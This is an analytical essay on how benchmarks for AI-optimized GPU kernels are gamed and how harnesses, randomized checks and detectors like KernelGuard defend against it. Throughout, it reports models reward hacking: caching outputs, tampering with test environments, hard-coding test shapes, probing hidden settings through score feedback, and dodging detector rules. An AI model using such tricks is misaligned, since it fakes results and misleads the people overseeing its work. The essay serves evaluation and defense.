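GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark of this kind. An AI model gets a real codebase and has to make it faster. It succeeds if the code still passes its tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare each patch with the expert's and vote several times on whether it was a reward hack. On average, 30% of recent models' attempts were hacks, and 18% were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Models stored the results of calls, tuned code to the tests, deleted features and tampered with the evaluation environment. The percentages depend on GPT-5's judgment, though Shetty and Jain tuned the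 judge by checking hundreds of its findings by hand. The 95% requirement removed many hacks, since crude tricks often fell short of the expert's speedup.

Running each test in a new process does little to protect against a changed environment. Suppose the task is to speed up NumPy, a Python library for arrays, and the test script also uses NumPy to compare the outputs. Each new test process loads the edited library from disk. If the edit makes the comparison function more lenient, whether by design or through a bug, every later test is more lenient too.

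The harness should take only the source files the task allows the candidate to change, apply them to a clean copy of the codebase, and delete that copy afterwards. The comparison should run in a separate process with its own copy of NumPy, in a directory the candidate can't write to. Read-only directories alone aren't enough, because the candidate has to change the library under test.

Compilation should be isolated too. Mareš warns that a contestant's program can obtain any file that the compiler can read, so a judge should hide the test data during compilation as well as at run time. GPU code often compiles inside the harness, on its first call. Triton also caches compiled kernels on disk, so each candidate should get an empty cache directory.

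The operating system can also hold data. The *isolate* manual lists a few Linux features that namespaces don't fully separate, including keyrings, which store passwords and encryption keys. One sandboxed program could leave data in a keyring for the next, so isolate disables keyrings by default. It also restricts file locks, which can carry information between two sandboxes running at the same time.

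Mareš and Blackham don't claim that their list of risks is complete. They say that proving it would require proving the whole Linux kernel correct, and a new version may add features that the sandbox doesn't yet cover. A GPU harness also depends on the GPU's driver, which the candidate must be able to use and which contest sandboxes were never designed to contain.

People are also tempted to reuse what they should replace, because reuse is faster. The developers of one contest judge found that creating a sandbox took around 100 milliseconds, longer than many small programs take to run, so they reuse sandboxes. That may be safe if the cleanup is thorough, but the result then depends on someone having thought of every place where data can remain.

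### LeftoverLocals

In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs didn't clear their local memory between one program's kernel and the next. Local memory is another name for the small, fast shared memory that Wafer's kernel overflowed. A second process, even one in a different container, could run a kernel that read what the first had left there.

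On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each kernel launch leaked about 5.5 megabytes. A single query to a language model with 7 billion parameters launches many kernels, so it leaked a total of about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the model's answer accurately.

By the time of the disclosure, Apple had corrected the flaw in its newest chips, the A17 and M3, but a MacBook Air with an M2 was still vulnerable. Qualcomm and Imagination issued patches, though Qualcomm's covered only some devices. AMD planned a driver mode that an administrator would have to turn on, which would clear local memory between processes and keep them from running in parallel. Trail of Bits did not observe the leak on the NVIDIA, Intel and Arm GPUs it tested.

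The danger is smaller for a benchmark than for a company whose customers share GPUs. The 5.5 megabytes would hold only a twelfth of the 67-megabyte matrix in the earlier example, and other kernels soon overwrite whatever is left there. But a short answer, or a note of which solver suited the last batch, would fit easily. The harness can close the channel by running its own kernel between candidates to overwrite the local memory of every processor on the chip. Organizers who use AMD hardware should also check whether the driver mode is on.

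The GPU's main memory can hold far more leftover data. CUDA's basic allocation call, `cudaMalloc`, doesn't clear the memory it reserves, according to its documentation. Drivers generally clear memory before giving it to a different process, but a harness needn't rely on this if it overwrites the memory itself. It should do the overwriting after the old worker exits and before the next one starts, because it can't overwrite memory that another process still holds.

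A hardware reset removes the need to list each kind of memory. NVIDIA's management tool can reset many of its data-center GPUs, but only with administrator rights and when no program is using the chip. Resetting the GPU and restarting the worker could take ten seconds or more per candidate, which is too slow for a search through thousands of kernels but practical for the ten best. If a top-scoring kernel slows down after a reset, the cause may be the loss of leftover state, a cooler chip, or a changed clock frequency. The harness should therefore time the reference after the same kind of reset.

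### Timing the whole application

If a kernel is too short to time from outside its process, the harness can time a longer operation that includes it. *RealisticTritonBench* puts the kernel back into the AI framework it came from and times the framework's responses from a separate program.

Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers merged into PyTorch and into vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving language models. The model under test gets a description of the change and writes the kernel. The kernel must pass the project's unit tests, and the AI model that uses it must stay as accurate as before. The time to the first token and the time for each later token must also stay close to those of the developers' version.

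This arrangement puts the clock out of the kernel's reach and also catches errors that a kernel test is likely to miss. One generated kernel for a mixture-of-experts model passed all its unit tests although it added partial sums in a varying order and rounded them differently from the original. The deviations were tiny, but they added up over dozens of layers and thousands of generated tokens and lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On average across the five AI models tested, 43% of kernels passed every unit test, but only 19% also met the accuracy and speed requirements.

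The drawback is that one kernel's effect is hard to detect in the total response time. The benchmark counts a task as solved if the response is at least 0.98 times as fast as with the developers' version. A kernel that accounts for 5% of the response time could therefore be about 40% slower than theirs and still pass. It would take around 16 runs to confirm with reasonable confidence that the same kernel had become 10% faster, but the benchmark averages only three.

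The opposite problem is a large change with no clear cause. On tasks that asked for a faster version of an existing kernel, GPT-5.4's time to first token improved 1.81-fold on average, while the other four models' averages were within 6% of no change. *RealisticTritonBench* attributes GPT-5.4's high overall figure mainly to the small number of correct kernels behind it. At most six of these tasks contributed to the 1.81-fold average, so if five had made no difference, the sixth would have had to produce its first token nearly six times as fast. Such a speedup could come from an excellent kernel, a bad measurement or a shortcut somewhere in the framework, and response time alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

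A shortcut is still possible because the kernel runs inside the framework's process. It can't change the outside clock, but it may be able to change the program whose responses the clock is timing. The accuracy and latency tests are also separate runs, so a kernel could do careful work in the accuracy run and careless work in the latency run. This would go unnoticed unless something checks the text that the model produces during the latency run. MLPerf added its comparison of timed and untimed answers for this reason.

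*RealisticTritonBench* argues that its design mitigates the three families of exploit that Lin and colleagues catalogued: hidden work, cached results and tampering. The argument about hidden work is convincing, and the other two are plausible. But the paper supports its claims only with reasoning and a short code example of a hidden stream, and reports no experiment in which anyone attacked the benchmark. The five models it tested wrote one kernel per task, without a thousand-step search for a higher score, so the absence of reported exploits provides little evidence that the benchmark would withstand such a search. A direct test would run kernels with known exploits, such as those from the SOL-ExecBench submissions, through the framework and count how many pass.

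Until someone does that, the full application is most useful as a second test for the few kernels that win in a fast harness, because an exploit would have to work in two quite different systems. If a kernel wins in the first and makes no visible difference in the second, its speedup may still be real. To check, the harness can measure the original kernel's share of the response time and calculate how much the response time should have improved.

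## How far randomized inputs can go

Isolation keeps the candidate away from the answers and the clock, but the harness still tests only a tiny fraction of the inputs that users will supply. The fifth premise of the ten-line sketch is that this fraction represents real use. Most harnesses draw their inputs at random, which supports a precise statistical claim, but a weaker one than people tend to assume.

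### What a run of passes proves

Suppose a kernel gives wrong answers on a fraction p of the inputs that a generator can produce. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence, for a kernel that passed all n tests:

$$p < 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a kernel passes all five of KernelBench's tests, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on less than 45% of inputs. With 100 tests, that limit falls to about 3%. For a large number of tests n, it is close to 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests. The faulty kernels in KernelBench's own experiment failed every test, but a kernel that fails on 40% of inputs still passes all five tests about 8% of the time.

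The limit also depends on four assumptions:

1. The test inputs are independent draws from the distribution that users draw from.
2. The comparison catches every wrong answer, which a loose tolerance prevents.
3. The harness draws the inputs after the kernel is finished, and judges only one kernel.
4. The kernel behaves the same way in every call, whatever calls came before.

A search breaks the third assumption. If an agent submits 1,000 kernels that each fail on 45% of inputs, about 50 of them will pass five tests by luck. Covering all 1,000 means replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/1,000, which raises the limit to about 9% for 100 tests and 86% for five, even if every kernel gets new inputs.

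Leftover state breaks the fourth assumption because a kernel's failure rate can change between calls. A kernel that computes its first five answers properly and then returns a stored array passes five tests and fails almost every later one, so the formula has no single failure rate to bound. Repeated inputs cause a similar problem, since a hundred passes on the same input are little better evidence than one. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs, some of which reported speedups above 1,000×, and explains that a kernel could return cached outputs after the first iteration and still pass the correctness checks.

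The formula holds only if the inputs are independent and the kernel starts every test in the same state. Using each input only once makes the inputs independent, and starting every test in a new process, with clean files and GPU memory, gives the kernel the same starting state.

### Checking the answer instead of the program

A harness can also put the randomness into the check. The earlier test of a matrix product, which multiplies both sides by a random vector, comes from the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, who found it in the 1970s. Take this example, in which C is supposed to be the product of A and B, and its last entry should be 12:

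$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}$$

1. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, say (1, 1).
2. It multiplies B by r, which gives (2, 4), and then A by the result, which gives (10, 22).
3. It multiplies C by r, which gives (10, 23).
4. The results differ, so C is wrong.

With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (4, 10), so the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible vectors expose it.

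Each round misses a wrong C at most half the time. A wrong C has at least one wrong entry. Suppose that entry is in column j and off by d, and the checker has chosen every entry of r except the jth. Switching the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, in the wrong entry's row, by d, so at most one of the two choices can make that difference zero. After 20 rounds with new vectors, the chance of missing a wrong product is below one in a million. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, those 20 rounds take less than 2% of the work of the full product.

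This guarantee holds for every input, however the candidate produced C, so leftover state can't weaken it. It covers only that one product, though, not the next call or the running time.

The candidate also must not have access to r before it submits C. If it has r early, it can pass the check every time by computing A(Br) with little work, putting that vector in a column of C where r has a 1, and filling the rest of C with zeros.

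Rounding weakens the guarantee, because the checker has to accept differences up to a threshold t. The argument about switching one entry then shows only that the checker has at least a 50% chance of catching an entry that is wrong by more than 2t. In the earlier FP32 example, rounding errors were about 0.0001 per entry. Adding up about 2,000 of them in each row gives a typical total of 0.0045, and t has to be around 0.025 to avoid false alarms across 4,096 rows. A single entry that is wrong by 0.01 would probably pass, although a direct comparison with the reference would catch it easily. Exact integer arithmetic, common in cryptography, keeps the full guarantee.

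### Programs that adapt to the questions

In the late 1980s Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this idea into a general theory of program checkers. A checker takes a program, an input and the program's answer. It must accept if the program is right on all inputs, and reject with high probability if this particular answer is wrong. It must also do much less work than computing the answer from scratch, since otherwise it could be a second implementation with the same bugs.

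Some checkers test a program's answer by running the program again on several related inputs, according to a grant summary on Grantome. For example, a program might be meant to multiply its input by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. To check its answer for 5, the checker picks a random number, say 60, and runs the program on 60 and on 65. The correct results are 16 and 51, and their difference, 35, is the right answer for 5.

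The same trick can correct a program's wrong answers. Blum et al. consider someone who receives an "extremely fast program" and has to decide whether to trust it, roughly as a kernel harness does. Their methods estimate how often the program is wrong on random inputs and, if that rate is low enough, compute the right answer for any input. In the example, 60 and 65 were each as likely to be drawn as any other number from 0 to 100, so if the program fails on 1% of inputs, the difference is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the program always fails on 5. Repeating with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains how both the test and the correction can efficiently reach any chosen level of confidence.

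This extends evidence from random inputs to rare ones, but it suits few GPU kernels. Matrix multiplication and convolution have the necessary additive structure, but ReLU doesn't. Rounding is also a problem. To disguise an input x as random, the checker must add a random number r much larger than x, and subtracting the two large results then loses digits. If r is 1,000 times as large as x, about 10 of FP32's 23 mantissa bits are lost.

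A program with memory can also defeat the method. Suppose the checker asks for the answers to x, r and x + r, and tests whether the first two add up to the third. The program can return any two arrays for x and r, detect that x + r is the sum of two earlier inputs, and return the sum of the two arrays. The answers pass the check even though all three are wrong.

*Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) studies programs like this, whose answers depend on earlier queries. Its solution is to query several copies of the program that can't communicate. If x, r and x + r go to three separate copies, no copy sees how the inputs are related. For a kernel, that means three processes with no shared files or leftover GPU memory, so the mathematical guarantee depends on the isolation. The harness still has to compare some answers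 with the reference, because a program that always returns zeros also passes this test. Cryptographers later found an alternative, which is to convert a checker that assumes a fixed function into one that assumes only that the program has limited memory.

### Inputs written to break a program

Programming contests rarely rely on random data alone. Organizers prepare hidden tests that include the largest and smallest allowed inputs and cases that defeat a plausible but wrong approach. For problems with many valid answers, the contest site Eolymp lets the organizer write a program that verifies the answer instead of comparing it to a stored one.

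Codeforces, another contest site, also lets contestants attack each other's code. In a standard round, a contestant who has locked her own solution can read the solutions of rivals in the same group and submit an input meant to break one. A successful "hack" earns 100 points and a failed one loses 50. The organizers add successful hacks to the final tests, so the tests improve as people study the code.

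Many hacks aim to make a program run too slowly. A common C++ hash table assigns each whole number to a bucket by dividing it by a known prime and taking the remainder. An attacker who supplies only multiples of that prime puts every number in the same bucket, so adding 100,000 numbers takes about 5 billion comparisons instead of about 100,000. Older versions of Java had a similar weakness. Their sorting routine for numbers chose its dividing points predictably, so attackers could arrange a list to make every division as lopsided as possible. Random data would practically never produce either case. Contestants defend their hash tables by mixing in a random number chosen when the program starts, which the attacker can't know.

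Random inputs can also miss bugs in kernels. A softmax raises e to the power of each input, and in FP32 the result overflows to infinity when the input exceeds about 88.7. Subtracting the largest number in the row first prevents this. A kernel that skips this step is slightly faster and passes every test on standard normal inputs, because a value above 88 will never come up, however many tests the harness runs.

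Zhang and colleagues found that models also exploit the test distribution. In one KernelBench task, a kernel has to apply ReLU to a 4,096-by-393,216 array of random numbers between 0 and 1. None is negative, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned arrays of exactly this shape unchanged and ran ReLU on all others. The harness reported a 374-fold speedup.

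This kernel was correct on other shapes, so testing them would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the shape and multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1. The negative inputs exposed the shortcut. The other changes revealed unintentional numerical mistakes, such as one in a group normalization kernel that computed variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when those inputs were tripled. Across seven models, the new tests caught at least one previously accepted kernel on 35 of the 250 problems.

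Zhang and colleagues time kernels only on the standard inputs, which leaves a gap. A kernel could first scan for negative numbers and return the input unchanged if it found none. This would pass all four tests and save up to half the memory traffic by never writing an output.

The researchers acknowledge that agents could anticipate four fixed transformations. They suggest having a language model read each kernel, guess what it assumes and write inputs that violate the assumption. This would automate what Codeforces calls hacking, in which contestants write inputs that break each other's solutions. An attack is easy to verify by running the kernel on the input and comparing the result with the reference, as long as the reference accepts that input. Failing to find an attack proves little.

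### What stays fixed when the values vary

New random values leave the array shapes, number formats and other settings as they were. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, measured how much this matters. The study covered 22 tasks for Apple GPUs, ten from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on them in a simple loop of 10 to 15 rounds:

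1. The model revises the current best kernel.
2. The harness tests and times the revision on a few known settings.
3. The revision replaces the current best if its score is higher.
4. After the last round, the harness tests the winner once on a setting that it never used during the search.

The final kernel beat the starting one by at least 5% on the known settings in 53 cases. In 16 of these (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out setting. Six of the 16 show the range of causes.

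| Task | Model | Speedup on known settings | On the held-out setting | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck (a proof step) | Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× | Fast path only for polynomials of degree 2 |
| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95× | 0.23× | Slow method for sizes it had not seen |
| Carry-less multiplication | Opus 4.7 | 2.10× | 0.34× | Subroutine that used too many registers in another mode |
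| Table lookup proof | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5× | Wrong answer | Incorrect constant in code that never ran in the search |
| Bucket sums | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87× | 1.02× | Method suited only to evenly spread data |
| Number-theoretic transform | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40× | 1.01× | Hardware already at its memory limit |

No prompt asked the models to game the benchmark, and the sumcheck instructions forbade hard-coding the settings. The winning kernel complied by reading the degree at runtime and branching on whether it was 2.

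The 30% is not a rate of cheating, because it includes two failures that Gallego judged harmless. One was the number-theoretic transform, where no kernel had room to improve. The figure also misses four kernels that passed because the task descriptions had given away the held-out setting, including one with a fast path written specifically for that setting. When Gallego removed the disclosures and repeated the searches, the special paths disappeared, and in one task the held-out result fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. The sample is also small. Even if the 53 wins were independent, the 95% range would run from about 20% to 44%. All the tests used one model of chip.

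The study's most useful result is probably the list of hidden settings that worked. Models could predict standard hash lengths and powers of two, but sizes such as 192 and 1,536 caught special paths because they are not powers of two. An unusual data distribution was also hard to prepare for. Correctness tests alone would have missed most of the problem, since eight of the nine kernels with specially tuned settings gave correct answers on the held-out setting but ran slower than the kernel they started from.

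Some people would consider this kind of tuning acceptable. Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep shapes fixed because building a shape into a kernel is a normal way to make it fast. A company that always multiplies matrices of one size loses nothing if other sizes are slow. Gallego's task descriptions specified general kernels, so the slowdowns count as faults there. A contract can settle this by listing the shapes and settings that a kernel must handle, and the harness can then test and time the kernel across that range.

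A test set can also leave out a whole category of input. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had already passed a suite of more than 900 C programs. It passed 97.8% of the benchmark's single-feature tests but 83.3% of the held-out tests. Most of the failures were programs that a compiler should reject, such as those with a `break` statement outside any loop. The original suite checked only valid programs, and random variations on them would have left the same gap.

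### Faster alone, no faster in use

A held-out setting still tests the kernel by itself. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the ICLR machine learning conference, compared such a test with a more realistic one. Agents spent 100 steps optimizing each of 43 KernelBench kernels and could see only the kernel's own speedup (the proxy task). The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast that model trained (the real task). They labeled a result as reward hacking if the proxy improved but training failed or got no faster.

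By that definition, 73.8% of the kernel optimizations were reward hacking. The proportion was 46.8% on ten algorithm problems, such as scheduling and packing, where agents saw scores for only some test cases. On the kernels, the gap between the share of tasks with proxy gains and the share with real gains grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

The label seems too broad, because the study doesn't show that three-quarters of the kernels relied on a trick. Noise can hide a real gain in a kernel that accounts for little of the training time, as it can when a harness times a whole application. Other kernels failed for reasons that matter to users but involve no trick, such as not supporting the gradients that training needs. The study does show that an isolated kernel's score predicts training speed poorly, and that more searching made the prediction worse.

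Asking the agents to look for reward hacking in their own work had mixed results. The researchers prompted this review after randomly chosen steps or whenever the score reached a new high. On the kernels, reviewing each new high reduced the hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. Random reviews after 15% of steps had a similar effect, but random reviews after 10% or 20% of steps had no effect, which suggests that noise explains some of the differences. On the algorithm problems, reviewing each new high raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

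Longer optimization doesn't always increase hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used the same comparison on a subset of KernelBench to test a line of agents produced by a search that repeatedly rewrote their code. Later agents in the line hacked less often, even though the search selected agents by a numerical grade. But that grade didn't include the kernel tasks, so the agents had not been optimizing the score that the researchers used to measure hacking.

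### Wider tests and later seeds

KernelBench version 0.1 added a function called `rand_mix`, which draws inputs from several distributions. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists the following, among others:

- normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1
- uniform between −1 and 1
- Laplace, which produces more extreme values than the normal
- exponential, which is always positive
- lognormal, which is always positive and occasionally very large.

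Either of the first two would have exposed the ReLU shortcut. The lognormal would expose the softmax that overflows, because about four in a million of its values exceed 88.7, which is one or two in each row of 393,216. But the function is optional. The lab describes normal inputs as the default, yet the ReLU task that Zhang and colleagues examined drew its inputs from 0 to 1.

Sakana's robust-kbench varies more of the task. Lange and colleagues gave most tasks several input configurations and several sets of starting weights, so that a kernel can't depend on one combination. Many tasks also test the backward pass, which computes the gradients for training. The search still optimized speed for a single configuration. When the researchers timed the winning kernels on new shapes, those for layer normalization and for a small linear layer with ReLU lost some of their advantage, while those for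 a larger ResNet block kept theirs.

Each kind of variation exposes different shortcuts.

| What the harness varies | What it exposes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Values from one distribution | Stored answers | Identity ReLU on positive numbers |
| Distribution, at the timed shape | Identity ReLU, overflow | Slow or wrong code for other shapes |
| Shape | Code that works only at the timed shape | Identity ReLU with a check for the timed shape |
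| Distribution and shape together | All of these | Errors on inputs that the generator almost never makes |

Variation helps most if nobody can see the choices in advance. A leaderboard could run its final test like this:

1. Entrants submit their code by a deadline, and the organizer stores a copy.
2. The organizer then draws one secret seed, which determines the shapes, distributions and values for everyone.
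3. The harness checks and times each entry on all of them, with a new process for each shape.
4. It compares each time with the reference's time on the same input, so that one large shape doesn't dominate the score.
5. The organizer publishes the seed with the results and never uses it again.

Publishing the seed lets others reproduce the test. Using one seed for all entries keeps the comparison fair, because some draws will be harder than others. The range of possible shapes has to be wide enough that an agent can't write a fast path for each one. If the harness chooses among 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, an agent can prepare for all three. Choosing any whole number from 1,000 to 5,000 makes preparing for every size much harder, though the contract must then require kernels that handle irregular sizes well.

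Withholding the test inputs from the prompt can help too. Zhang and colleagues found four hacks that had passed their hidden tests. When they generated new kernels for those tasks without showing the models the input values or dimensions, the hacks did not reappear.

### How scores give away hidden tests

An agent can learn something about a hidden test each time it gets a score from it. Suppose a harness keeps one matrix size secret and reports only whether a new kernel beats the previous best. The agent adds a fast path for a different likely size in each submission, and when the harness reports an improvement, the agent has found the secret size. With 20 likely sizes, this takes at most 20 submissions. The agent doesn't have to intend this, because a loop that keeps whatever scores best ends up with the same kernel.

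Gallego proves a limit on how misleading such a score can become. Suppose the harness holds N hidden cases, drawn at random from all the cases that matter, and its feedback over the whole search amounts to k bits. With confidence 1 − β, the measured average exceeds the true one by no more than

$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where B is the difference between the best and worst possible scores on one case. In Gallego's example, a search has ten rounds, three cases and one bit of feedback per round. At 95% confidence, r is 1.33 times B, which is more than the entire scale, so the limit guarantees nothing. Bringing r down to a tenth of B would take about 530 cases. If the harness instead reports three speeds per round as 64-bit numbers, it would take about 67,000. That figure is a worst case, since most of the digits in a measured speed are noise and tell the agent very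 little.

Gallego also proves that an agent can exploit one-bit answers at close to this rate. For example, 400 hidden cases might fall at random into 100 equally likely types, such as matrix sizes, and a kernel could recognize each case's type and run faster on some types by running slower on others.

1. The agent takes two types and submits a kernel that favors one at the other's expense.
2. If the score rises, the favored type must be more common among the hidden cases.
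3. The agent repeats this for the other 49 pairs.
4. It submits a kernel that favors the more common type in every pair.

The final kernel is no better on average across all possible cases, since every gain has an equal loss. Its measured score still rises, and the expected rise is at least a sixteenth of the gain on one favored case. The attack works only if some types of case recur and a kernel can recognize them. Gallego shows that recognizing individual settings gains the agent almost nothing when the range of settings is so wide that values rarely repeat.

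A harness can safely give unlimited feedback on random values that it never reuses, but not on a short list of hidden shapes. It can slow the leak of information about those shapes by reporting less. Zhang and colleagues warn against telling a model which hidden test it failed, because the model could then adjust its kernel to that test without fixing the bug. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which reveals a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Small changes to a kernel then usually give the model no information, though the margin also hides small real improvements.

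The safest arrangement uses separate tests for the search and for the final result. The agent can see every score from the search tests. The final test uses shapes and distributions drawn after the search ends, and its result must not influence which kernel the agent submits. If the kernel fails and the agent resumes the search, even that single failure is feedback, so the next final test needs a new draw.

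## Catching what prevention misses

Some false results will get past even a well-isolated harness that uses fresh inputs, so benchmark owners also check passing kernels for cheating. A detector can miss cheats, but it can also wrongly flag a legitimate kernel, and that mistake may deny an entrant a prize or steer a search away from a good idea. The easiest kind of detector to run needs only the kernel's running time.

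### Times the hardware can't reach

A GPU can do only so many operations and move only so many bytes in a second. If a task needs a known amount of each, its running time can't be shorter than

$$T_{SOL} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak rate}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

The formula takes the larger of the two times because a GPU can calculate and move data at once. This is the speed-of-light bound in SOL-ExecBench's score. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works it out for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100:

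1. The product needs 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion.
2. At the chip's peak BF16 rate of 990 trillion operations a second, they take 0.138 milliseconds.
3. Reading both inputs once and writing the output once moves about 100 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes a second, that takes about 0.03 milliseconds.
4. The larger figure is 0.138 milliseconds, so any faster time is suspect.

Real kernels rarely get this close, because the calculation assumes that the arithmetic units are never idle and that launching the kernel takes no time. The lab therefore recommends looking more closely even at a kernel that exactly reaches the bound.

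The automatic check in KernelBench is cruder. It also times the reference and prints a warning if the candidate is more than 10 times as fast, but the kernel still passes. A threshold like this depends on how good the reference is, and it would wrongly flag the legitimate 51-fold speedup that Lange and colleagues found on one badly designed task.

Many cheats still take longer than the speed-of-light bound, so the bound doesn't catch them. For example, a kernel could compute only half the output of the multiplication above in 0.25 milliseconds, when computing all of it takes 0.5. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the bound. A kernel could be 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the bound, so cheating could make it another 10 times faster without crossing the bound.

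The bound is also weak where nobody knows how many operations a task needs. For an eigensolver, that number depends on the method. Twinkle's cached eigensolver averaged 1.2 milliseconds, well above the roughly 0.17 milliseconds that memory traffic alone requires even for the batch of 640 matrices.

The peak rate has to match the number format. For the same multiplication on an H100, NVIDIA's rated speeds give these bounds:

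| Format | Peak rate (trillion operations a second) | Bound (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 2.0 |
| TF32 | 495 | 0.28 |
| BF16 | 990 | 0.138 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 0.07 |

Suppose a task requires FP32 and a kernel finishes in 0.3 milliseconds, faster than the FP32 bound allows. The kernel probably used a smaller format, but a harness that applied the BF16 bound would not flag it.

Legitimate kernels can also run faster than a bound. The accurate kernel that splits each FP32 number into three BF16 numbers replaces one FP32 multiplication with at most nine in BF16. These could take as little as 1.25 milliseconds, while the FP32 bound is 2.0 milliseconds.

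Other legitimate shortcuts reduce the number of operations. In KernelBench's task with two lower triangular matrices, a kernel that skips the known zeros needs about a sixth of the usual operations. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their tool calculates bounds from array shapes, not values, so it can overlook savings from structured or repeated data. Data left in the L2 cache can also make a kernel faster than the memory bound, unless the harness clears the cache first.

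SOL-ExecBench therefore treats a time below the bound as a reason to review both the kernel and the bound. This seems right, since automatic rejection would exclude some of the most inventive honest work.

### KernelGuard

GPU MODE's competitions needed a detector that could handle thousands of submissions a day from entrants who could read the evaluation code. Baslak and colleagues built one called KernelGuard, which has three layers:

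- Rules written by experts search each submission's code for known tricks.
- Conservative lower limits on running time catch physically impossible results.
- A language model with access to tools investigates submissions for cheating.

KernelGuard turns each of the language model's high-confidence findings into a new rule. People can inspect the rules, and running them takes less compute than using the model to detect the same trick again. A simple rule might reject any code that replaces `elapsed_time`, but it would miss code that assembles that name from fragments at runtime.

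Over 32 days and three AMD competitions, the share of submissions recognized as hacks fell ninefold after KernelGuard went into use, from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998). If another 2% of submissions had used a trick that neither the rules nor the model could detect, both before and after, the true rate would have fallen from 5.45% to 2.37%, a drop of a little more than half. If entrants responded to rejections by switching to tricks that KernelGuard missed, the true rate might hardly have fallen at all.

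The counts are also of submissions rather than entrants, so one agent that submits hundreds of variations on a single cheat can raise the rate noticeably, and stopping that agent lowers it again. The mix of tasks and entrants may also have changed over the 32 days. A better experiment would run KernelGuard silently on all entrants, enforce its decisions for a random half, and have people audit a sample from both halves.

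Audits elsewhere show that the amount of cheating found can depend heavily on how auditors look for it. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) individually checked 1,518 runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs under ordinary instructions. Differences between the models probably explain some of this gap, but are very unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

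Randomly auditing accepted submissions can put an upper limit on the rate of cheats that a detector misses. If people read 500 accepted submissions and find no cheats, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence, which is more than the 0.37% that KernelGuard reported. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires reading about 3,000 submissions and finding no cheats.

### Judges and false accusations

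As cheating becomes rarer, a detector's accusations become less reliable. Take a language-model judge that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest kernels, and give it 10,000 submissions:

| Share that cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest kernels flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 1,305 | 86 | 94% |
| 0.37% | 33 | 100 | 25% |

The judge is equally good in both rows, but three out of four flags in the second row are false. A flag should therefore lead to a second check, such as a run with new inputs or a human review, before anyone loses a place on the leaderboard.

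One participant describes a false accusation in *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*. METR set up a public challenge to write a fast prefix sum in Triton, with Claude reviewing entries for reward hacking. The participant added `num_stages=2`, an ordinary setting that helps hide memory delays. Claude judged the kernel legitimate, but the system still reported reward hacking and kept the entry off the leaderboard. The kernel processed about 423,000 elements a second, slightly below the participant's baseline of about 430,000, so suspicious speed can't have been the reason. This is a single account, but it shows why entrants need a way to appeal.

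A judge's performance depends on what it has to read. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested judges on programming problems where agents could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little.

Results were much worse on HackBench, which Meta released in October 2026. According to 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, it has 169 logs of AI agents doing research, 41 with naturally occurring cheating and 128 with cheating that the researchers inserted. A log contains 264 commands on average, and the median log has only one cheating command, which the judge has to identify.

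HackBench scores this with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged commands that really are cheating) and recall (the share of cheating commands that the judge flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

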